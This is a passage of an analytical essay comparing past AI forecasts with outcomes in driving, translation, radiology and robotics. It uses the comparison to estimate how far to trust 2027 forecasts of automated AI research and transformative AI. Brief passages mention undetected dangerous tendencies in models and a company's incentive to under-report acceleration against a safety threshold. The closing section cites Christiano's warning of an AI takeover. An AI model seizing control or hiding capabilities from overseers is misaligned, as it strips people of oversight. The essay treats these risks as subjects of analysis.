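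Also, a low error rate may not be enough. Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology* quotes the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who expects even a system more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist to make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Mousa heard of one that labels surgical staples as bleeding. A hospital would struggle to defend that mistake, though it can defend one that any good doctor might have made. The inequality above could include this by giving strange errors more weight, but L would then be difficult to predict.

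### Rival causes, case by case

The next table gives a rough judgement of how much each cause has contributed to the delays in each field.

| Cause | Driving | Translation | Radiology | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, costly errors | Large | Large for law and medicine, otherwise small | Medium | Small so far |
| Law and liability | Small to medium | Small outside courts and hospitals | Large | Small |
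| Cost per unit | Medium | Very small | Very small | Large |
| Work left out of the forecast | Medium | Small | Large | Medium |
| Rising demand | Unclear | Large, for jobs only | Large, for jobs only | Medium, for jobs only |
| Missing capability | Large | Large until the 2020s | Large for most scans | Very large |

Liability matters most in radiology. Malpractice insurers now often write contracts that cover only scans a licensed doctor has reviewed, and one insurer calls its version an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Digital Diagnostics, whose software detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor, gets around this by promising to reimburse clinics for the software's mistakes. The promise applies only under the conditions on the label. For example, the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the software must refuse blurred photographs. These conditions limit the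 software's use, much as a mapped service area limits where a driverless taxi can operate.

Some hospital managers think the law is the only remaining obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. The executive who wrote the article, whose company sells AI tools to radiologists, disagrees. Neither is neutral, since Katz's hospitals pay radiologists' salaries and the executive's company needs radiologists as customers.

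But law and reliability aren't fully separate causes. American regulators demand more of software that works alone because a hidden defect could do so much harm, so these stricter rules reflect the same concern about rare errors. A rule is an independent cause only to the extent that it would remain after the software became good enough. Medicare's requirement that a physician do the final read seems to be an independent cause, since it makes no exception for accurate software.

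In driving, permits have delayed companies by months more often than by years. In 2023, for instance, California's regulator postponed a vote on letting Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Ehsan notes that courts and insurers in many countries still have to settle who pays when a car with no driver crashes. This could make Musk's worldwide forecast come true later, but it can't explain why Tesla has been slow in Texas.

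The cost of each additional unit explains almost nothing about software that reads scans or translates. CheXNet, a free program released in 2017 to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, classifies a scan in under a second on an ordinary graphics card. Unit cost matters more for physical machines. In *The Myth Buster*, Brooks argues that robots that lift things might become twice as efficient but not three or four times as efficient, so their price won't fall exponentially the way the price of computing did.

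Driverless cars are somewhere in between. Another of Christiano's readers calculated that Tesla's driving computer used 36 watts, or about 0.7% of the battery over ten hours of driving. A computer ten times as powerful would reduce the car's range by about 6% and might add tens of thousands of dollars to its price. A language model in a data centre doesn't run on a battery, and its owner can spread the cost of the hardware over many users. Developers of chatbots could therefore improve their systems just by making them larger, which carmakers could do only to a limited degree.

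Cost and missing capability are often the same obstacle at different times. Brooks's example in *Deployment at scale takes decades* is a method that lets a robot map its surroundings. As the robot moves, small errors accumulate in its estimate of where it is. When it recognises a place it has visited before, it can correct that estimate and all the earlier ones since its last visit. Brooks and a French team published the idea independently in 1985, and hundreds of researchers then worked on it for 20 years. The version that uses cameras became practical at scale only when demand for AI had made powerful chips cheap. Even a forecaster who understood the method perfectly in 1985 would have had no way to foresee who would pay for the chips.

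Forecasters also overlook parts of the job. At the December shareholder meeting where Musk was 99% confident about self-driving, an investor asked about owning one of Tesla's two-seat taxis. Musk answered that "the taxi life is a hard life" and mentioned the "unspeakable things" passengers sometimes do. Besides driving, a taxi driver cleans the car, discourages vandalism and deals with breakdowns. A company with thousands of cars can spread the cost of this work, but an owner with one car can't, which is presumably part of why Musk expects Tesla to keep most of the two-seaters.

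A commenter on Christiano's post describes a general pattern in which everyone thinks problem X is the main obstacle to using a technology, but after solving X, developers find many smaller problems that they also have to solve. This describes driverless taxis well, but it fits the translation of ordinary documents less well, because producing the text is most of the job. In radiology, the work other than reading scans takes more time than the reading itself. But the estimate that reading takes about a third of a radiologist's time comes from a 2012 study of hospital staff, and it may be too low for the many radiologists who now work from home and do little else.

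Rising demand can delay the loss of jobs to a machine, though not the machine's deployment. This happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. In the United States, the use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. If productivity rose as much in American hospitals as in Vancouver, demand grew more than productivity for plain X-rays but less for CT. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. The economist Christoph Herpfer gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a similar example from accounting, where people expected spreadsheets to eliminate the profession in the 1990s but accountants moved into advisory work.

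For translators, demand may no longer be growing fast enough. Slator gives an official estimate of 78,300 American jobs for translators and interpreters in 2023, and O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* gives 75,300 for 2024. This fall of about 4% could be noise, since it is one year's change in an estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of 2% over the following decade. AI Directory's *AI tools changing translation work cutting demand for humans*, which summarises a Financial Times article, puts translators' share of American employment almost 20% below its peak. In China, though, the number of translators is still growing by 0.9% a year. The losses may also be uneven. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a market in which cheap work is under threat while expensive work still needs skilled people.

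The longest delays came from missing capability. Dostert, Simon and Gou forecast things that no machine of their time could do, and changes in law or price would not have made their forecasts come true. Even in radiology, the software worked well in fewer settings than the headlines suggested. Accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that hadn't supplied the training data, and of the models whose test sites were disclosed in 2024, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Adoption looked slow partly because hospitals were correctly declining software that would have worked badly for them.

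### Brooks's four time scales

Many of these mistakes fit the argument in Brooks's essay on four time scales that forecasters expect deployment or economic change to happen as fast as research or hype.

Brooks's history of neural networks shows how this can happen. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 and settled on the modern form around 1960, but neural networks became the dominant method for image recognition only in 2012. Once an idea works in the laboratory, he says, major improvements often appear every six months or so. Someone who starts following the field at that point sees only the fast progress. Hype grows even faster. He recalls that no buses in San Francisco carried advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, and a year later almost every AI advertisement on a bus was for one.

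Deployment doesn't speed up to match. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987 and first rode in Google's car in 2012. Software adoption is also slower than people expect. Bell Labs began developing the operating system Unix in 1969, a free version called Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012.

This explanation fits General Motors, which had working test cars in 2017 and expected to run taxis at scale two years later. It fits Hinton even better, because he predicted the fate of a profession directly from a research result. But it doesn't explain the errors of Dostert and Simon, who misjudged the research itself. It also doesn't explain why researchers expected mathematics to take so much longer than it did, since a forecaster could have accepted Brooks's essay and still predicted the Putnam result for 2050.

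The speeds are also less regular than the essay implies. Google Translate reached over 500 million people within ten years, half the time that Brooks considers typical for software. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him too. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions in 2018 and 582 times eight years later, which Brooks puts at 38% growth a year. Almost any technology can also look slow if the starting point is early enough. Driverless taxis took 33 years to reach the public counting from the Munich car, but eight counting from Brooks's ride in 2012. The essay is a good reason to ask which kind of change a forecast is about, but its figures are too imprecise to correct the forecast's date.

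### Which comparisons survive selection

The forecasts in the table are not a random sample. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts, and half of the events come later than predicted and half come earlier. If writers then quote 40% of the forecasts that were too optimistic and 10% of those that were too pessimistic, readers will see 20 of the first kind and five of the second. They will conclude that experts are too optimistic 80% of the time, although the experts had no such bias.

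Something like this probably happened with driverless cars. Most of the insiders Christiano consulted in 2016 thought his even odds were too optimistic, but they didn't publicize that view. He also says that his own misses on AI over the following seven years went about equally in both directions, though this is his own count and may be biased in his favor.

Like the 2016 survey, Brooks's predictions avoid most of this problem, because he fixed the list in advance and scores all of it. By mid-2026 he had scored every prediction dated before 2030. Of the 19 that remained, five are for things he doesn't expect before 2050. But he still chose what went on the list. He almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew he had no expertise in the subject. That was sensible, but his score therefore reflects only the questions he felt able to answer.

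Selective memory of forecasts distorts comparisons between events less than comparisons between forecasts. Free web translation came before professional-quality machine translation, and driverless taxis came before laundry robots, whatever anyone had predicted. The record of Tesla's supervised and unsupervised software and the growth in radiologists' employment also don't depend on what was forecast. The evidence for and against the reliability explanation consists mostly of such facts, so it would change little if people had remembered different forecasts.

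The stretch factors are much more fragile. Translation's factor of 8.8, four times that of General Motors' taxis, rests on one remark from 1954. Musk made three of the 18 forecasts, and all three are among the eight that are open and overdue. It would be a mistake to rank the four fields by these numbers. The median also shouldn't be treated as an expert's typical error, because the table leaves out the engineers who told Christiano that 50% was crazy.

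## What base rate the cases give for transformative AI

On November 10, 2026, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Musk's past forecasts may be a reason to add a few years to that date. To estimate how many, one can multiply the wait by past stretch factors, count how often past forecasts came true on time, or calculate how much hearing "soon" should change a listener's mind. The answers differ a lot, mainly because they depend on which past forecasts one compares with this one.

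### Earlier attempts to learn from AI forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than other people and that both groups tended to place AI about twenty years away. They also tested and rejected the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 22% of the predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

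The comparison between experts and others rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala used to identify experts probably recorded how each person had justified a prediction instead. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. When Armstrong compared the right groups, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. So the people trying to build AGI were the most optimistic, and other AI researchers were much less likely to predict it in about twenty years.

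Famous predictions also give a misleading picture of what researchers believed. Muehlhauser (2016) found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much there was. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50 years. About 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people one interviewer contacted in 2011 and 2012.

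In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of the AI Futures Project's forecast. He guessed that by 1978 a machine would be able to design better machines, setting off an "explosive development in science". By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994. His date had slipped 16 years in eight years, twice as fast as Musk's dates for driverless cars have slipped.

Tom Davidson, a researcher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to do without forecasts. Davidson (2021), in *Report on semi-informative priors*, asked what someone should expect who knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI and how similar projects had gone. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains, the model treats each year as one attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The simplest way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule, which puts the probability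 of success on the next attempt at

(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

By 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, counting from the field's founding conference in 1956. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson found "severe problems" with this calculation, according to Open Philanthropy. The most obvious is that the rule gives an even chance of success in the first year, so in 1956 it would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within ten years.

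Davidson therefore made the chance of success on the first attempt, f, something the forecaster chooses. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year becomes

1 ÷ (1 ÷ f + n)

With f at 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 4%. The forecaster also has to choose when the attempts began, what counts as an attempt, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. Defining an attempt as a fixed amount of computing or research effort instead of a year raises the estimate, because recent years then contain many more attempts. Davidson's central estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

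These figures are a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about current AI systems. A forecast made in December 2026 should also account for everything AI has become able to do since those cases.

### The forecast for 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI Futures Project's "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

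Most of their methods gave dates in 2027. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement gave July or September. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Their more detailed model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the acceleration METR had just measured at Anthropic. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on recent data from the same company.

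The forecast will also be hard to score. No company is likely to face the choice in the definition, since it can employ people and use AI together, and outsiders may not learn which it would choose. A deliberate slowdown would excuse the forecasters for missing their date, much as regulators could give Musk an excuse for missing his. But a slowdown that large should be visible, and the group has good reason to mention one because it is calling for one.

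The group's dates have moved in both directions, whereas Musk's have moved later almost every year. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might develop in *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates were later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automating coding, an easier milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. At that point, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of reaching the AI researcher milestone before 2029.

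### Multiplying the wait

The end of 2027 is about 14 months after November 10, 2026. The table multiplies this wait by the median stretch factor of either all 18 forecasts compared earlier or a subset of them.

| Past forecasts used | Median stretch factor | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|
| The four that came true early | 0.35 | April 2027 |
| The seven that covered mental work other than driving | 0.8 | October 2027 |
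| The ten that have come true | 1.4 | June 2028 |
| All 18 | At least 1.9 | January 2029 or later |
| All except the four early ones | At least 2.2 | May 2029 or later |

The seven forecasts about mental work are those by Dostert, Simon and Hinton, and those about Python, the Putnam contest, the MATH test and the Mathematical Olympiad. Their median factor is below 1, but the factors range from 0.3 to 8.8. Even among all 18 forecasts, the middle half of the factors runs from 1.4 to at least 4.5. That would put the AI researcher milestone anywhere from mid-2028 to the end of 2031 or later.

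Multiplying by a stretch factor probably corrects too little when the forecast wait is this short. Waymo's promise of driverless rides within a few months had a stretch factor of about 6, but it came true only 2.4 years late. The other forecasts of driverless taxis and trucks that came true were between 1.3 and 3.1 years late, whether the promised wait was two years or seven. If the length of a delay depends little on the length of the promised wait, it makes more sense to add the median delay of two and a half years to the end of 2027, which gives mid-2030.

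Multiplying the forecast wait by a fixed factor also magnifies any change in the forecast. Kokotajlo's August forecast implied a wait of about 2.4 years, which a factor of 1.9 would have corrected to early 2031. Applied to his November forecast, the same factor gives January 2029. The corrected date moved about two years earlier because he had moved his own date by at least a year.

A group's own record is arguably a better guide than other people's. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the authors' scenario had predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. At those rates, the scenario's timeline would take 1.5 or 1.3 times as long, putting the milestone between May and August 2028. But the group's most recent large mistake was to underestimate how much AI would speed up progress.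 In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the speedup Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's findings. If that inference is right, the model's Brier score on this question was at least 0.92.

### Counting the forecasts that came true on time

Laplace's rule can also estimate the chance that the next forecast comes true on time. Each past forecast is a trial, which counts as a success if the event happened by the predicted date.

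| Cases counted | On time | Total | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 forecasts | 4 | 18 | 25% |
| Those whose date has passed | 2 | 16 | 17% |
| All except the four early ones | 0 | 14 | 6% |
| Forecasts covering mental work whose date has passed | 2 | 5 | 43% |
| Tasks in the 2016 survey whose date has come | 4 or 5 | 9 | 45% or 55% |
| AI predictions that had failed by 2012 | 0 | 15 | 6% |

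The 25% estimate is too high because of the bias towards early arrivals described earlier. Counting only forecasts whose date has passed removes the Putnam and Olympiad forecasts and lowers the estimate to 17%. Excluding all early arrivals would be a worse mistake, because it would remove the successes and make the estimate zero.

The figures from the 2016 survey look the best, but they should be close to 50%. The researchers gave median dates, by which about half the events should have happened. If 95% had happened on time, the forecasts would be as badly calibrated as if 5% had. The figures also cover only the nine of the survey's 32 tasks described earlier. Still, they show that automation needn't arrive later than forecast, on average, when researchers give their forecasts in private, for a fixed list of tasks, and with nothing to sell.

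Other forecasts collected in this way have had similar results. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* looked at 34 questions about AI whose answers are now known, and found no evidence that the predictions of experienced forecasters and AI safety experts were biased towards fast or slow progress.

The last row of the table shows the biggest problem with Laplace's rule. The 15 predictions of human-level AI all failed because nobody had built it by 2012, so they are not 15 separate pieces of evidence. If we count them as a single failure, the estimate rises from 6% to 33%. The right number of trials is between one and 15, since the predictions came from different decades and people had different reasons for them. The same problem affects the two due forecasts that came true, since both depended on how quickly language models improved.

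A base rate anywhere from 17% to 43% is defensible for the AI researcher milestone. The lower figure comes from treating it as a typical forecast of automation, and the higher one from treating it as a forecast about mental work. The higher figure rests on only five cases, so one more failure would reduce it to 38%, and one more success would raise it to 50%.

Collecting more old forecasts would not teach us much more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and learned little from them, partly because many were too imprecise to score.

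### How much hearing "soon" should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule gives a different way to use the record. It starts with the odds that someone would have given before hearing the forecast, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing "soon" if it is true ÷ chance of hearing "soon" if it is false)

For Musk's forecasts of self-driving cars, the ratio was at most 1.1. For AI researchers, we can also set only an upper limit, 1 divided by their rate of false alarms, because we have no case to check in which human-level AI was about to arrive.

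In the 1972 survey, 27% of the scientists said "within 20 years" and were wrong, so the ratio can be at most 1 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.7. Among AGI researchers' predictions, 54% fell 10 to 25 years ahead. If we use that figure instead, and assume the same share would have predicted this range even when it was wrong, the ratio can be at most about 1.9.

A forecast of "next year" is much bolder than either group's forecasts and should produce fewer false alarms. The AI Futures Project's own record is more relevant to such a forecast. None of its four earlier sets of dates, from April 2025, the turn of the year, the spring and August, had a median within 14 months. Under Laplace's rule, none in four gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in 6, and therefore a ratio of at most 6. This is generous to the group, because three of those 14-month periods haven't ended and the same few people produced all four sets.

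The table shows the probability after hearing the forecast.

| Probability beforehand | Ratio 1.1 (Musk) | Ratio 1.9 (AGI researchers) | Ratio 3.7 (1972 survey) | Ratio 6 (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 11% | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| 25% | 27% | 38% | 55% | 67% |

The starting probability matters more than the ratio. Someone who relied only on Davidson's model would start at about 1% for 2027 and remain sceptical no matter who was speaking. Someone who started at 25% because of what AI did in mathematics in 2026 would reasonably end up near the group's own view. The 17% to 43% from Laplace's rule don't belong in the first column, because those figures describe events that somebody had already forecast.

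People who work at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they also have shares and reputations at stake. Musk's record suggests that they would exaggerate, but there is some evidence of the opposite at Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, its central estimate was just below 2, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR, which reviewed the document, thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A speed-up of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company had a reason to report a lower number. Insiders' bias depends on how a particular statement would affect them, and it doesn't always favor short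 timelines.

Readers can easily count the same evidence twice here. The AI Futures Project moved its dates mostly because of METR's findings, so anyone who has already taken those findings into account should change their mind much less in response to the new forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point about METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. People inside the laboratories had been saying for months that their private information pointed to short timelines, and he thinks that anyone who was astonished when METR looked at that information had not been listening to them properly.

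In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews draws a broader lesson from people who staked their careers on AI in the 2010s, which he admits he considered a bad bet at the time. Their success deserves some weight, but he is describing people who became prominent because the bet paid off. The comparison should also include people who staked their careers on AI in 1965 or 1985, since they were just as committed.

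### Why AI research may be easier to automate than driving

Several obstacles that delayed driverless cars barely exist inside an AI laboratory. A company needs no permit from a transport regulator to let an AI system write its training code. The company is also its own customer, so it doesn't have to persuade hospitals, insurers or the public to adopt the system. It can use a system that fails half the time if the good results are worth more than the time spent finding them.

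Many errors in AI research also show up quickly. If a model suggests a change to the training method, researchers can try it on a small model and measure the result. A bad idea then wastes some computing time. Because that loss is small, the inequality used earlier implies that removing the person can be worthwhile even with a high failure rate.

Some errors are harder to catch. A large training run may take months, so choosing what to put into it matters a great deal. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them. A new model might also have dangerous tendencies that tests don't reveal. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make an AI researcher of this kind safe to rely on. If they are right, the reliability argument is a good reason for laboratories to wait, but laboratories may not do so. American hospitals adopted poor mammogram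 software once someone paid them to use it.

The best reason to treat AI research differently is that outsiders have now measured an acceleration. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR measured progress with an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

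METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 90% faster and 80% of that increase is due to AI, then AI alone has made progress about 72% faster, which matches the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

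The estimate is still uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the factor to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI has improved fastest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of it. Outsiders were in a much worse position with Tesla, where only the forecaster had the data.

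Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing doesn't speed up, researchers' work has to increase by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. Since each new idea is harder to find than the last, she arrives at roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff estimated about 12 when asked informally.

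A factor of 10 would mean that AI had cut the time researchers spend on the same work by 90%. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures for October, when agents finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The companies and their models differ, and an expert can get a lot from an agent that needs some help. Even so, the conflict is a reason to suspect that either the measured acceleration or Cotra's assumption about computing power is too high.

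Armstrong and Sotala thought in 2012 that people could predict progress that comes from steady work, such as the yearly improvement in computer chips, but not progress that needs a new insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The AI Futures Project extends trends, which works only if progress doesn't depend on a missing insight. The need for new insights has been a weaker objection to this method since Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, because AI systems may be able to supply some of them.

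All this makes the forecasts about mental work a better comparison than the whole set of 18, and favours the higher base rate of 43%. It doesn't justify a rate much higher than that, because the mathematics forecasts were about exams and proofs, which someone can mark, whereas an AI company's best researchers also decide what is worth trying.

### Why transforming the economy may take longer

A company could reach the AI Futures Project's milestone without the rest of the economy changing much that year. Transformative AI, as defined earlier, requires an economic effect comparable to cheap simulated experts in every field. The delays in driving, radiology and translation are more relevant to transformative AI, because they show what happens between a machine's first success and its widespread use.

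The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for a slow transition in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between developing AI methods, building products with them, and spreading those products through the economy. In their view, the last step can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, which usually takes decades. One of their examples is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came around forty years later, after owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

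On this view, METR could be entirely right about Anthropic and economic transformation might still not be much closer. Hospitals would still need someone to accept liability, and courts would still want a translator's signature. Brooks's estimate that software takes at least twenty years to scale up also implies a delay. If AI matched top experts in 2029, his estimate would put widespread use in 2049 or later. If AI instead spread in the ten years that Google Translate took to reach half a billion people, the date would be 2039.

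These examples may not apply to AI that can do both managers' and workers' jobs. Factory owners were slow to reorganise because they had to work out a new layout and teach it to people. AI at the level of a top expert could design the new organisation, and a new company could adopt that design from the start without waiting for an old one to change. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples all come from technologies that people had to work out how to use. So the disagreement is largely about whether human organisations would still be the slowest part. They probably would be for some years in medicine and law, where rules require a person, but they may already not be in software and mathematics.

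Physical work is a firmer limit. If manufacturers doubled their output of humanoid robots every year from the 13,000 they shipped in 2025, their cumulative output would not pass 100 million until 2037. That would be enough to replace about 3% of the world's workers if each robot replaced one person. If output tripled every year, it would reach that total in 2033. The robots would also need hands that work, which Tesla still doesn't have. Better AI could help design the hands and the factories, but someone would still have to build the factories, test the hands until they wear out, and mine the metals.

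How much this matters depends on the definition of transformative AI. Cheap simulated experts could transform science, finance, law and software without robots, but a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution almost certainly requires them. Neither has happened before, so past cases can't supply a base rate as they can for forecasts of a single capability. They do support adding a separate delay for deployment, which has ranged from almost nothing for mathematical proofs to at least seven years for reading mammograms unattended.

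### Christiano's 30%

In the July 2023 post about his lost bets on driverless taxis, Paul Christiano gave about a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, using the definition based on simulated experts. He thought, in hindsight, that he should have given the taxis the same probability in 2016.

His losses had changed his mind only slightly, which a short calculation shows was reasonable. Suppose he had thought it equally likely that his forecasts were well calibrated and that events happened half as often as he said. Something he called 60% likely would then fail to happen 40% of the time if he was well calibrated and 70% of the time if he was overconfident. One such failure would raise the chance that he was overconfident from 50% to 64%, and lower the real probability of the next event he called 60% likely from 45% to about 41%.

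He also saw differences between the two cases. He had spent 10 to 20 hours studying driverless cars but thousands on AI. A reader objected that more hours don't help if the forecaster's basic assumptions are wrong, which is true, although more hours do give him more chances to find out. More importantly, people working on driverless cars had told him that 30% was too high for the taxis, while the AGI researchers he most respected tended to think 30% was too low for transformative AI. He had lost his bets by trusting his own view over the specialists', so losing them gave him a reason to raise his estimate for AI as well as to lower it.

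The AGI researchers Christiano respected were not a random sample, and Armstrong's corrected figures suggest that people who work on AGI are more optimistic than other AI researchers. But Christiano's own estimate of 30% differed only modestly from the sceptics' view. It is equivalent to a constant chance of about 3.5% a year over ten years.

By November 2026 he sounded far more worried. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He gave no number. A takeover is a different event from an economic transformation, but it would presumably need AI at least as capable, so he must think AI that capable is at least as likely as a takeover by late 2029. His 2023 rate implied about a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving in any three-year period. Unless he calls a risk below 10%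 "high", he now expects transformative AI considerably sooner than he did when he lost the bets.
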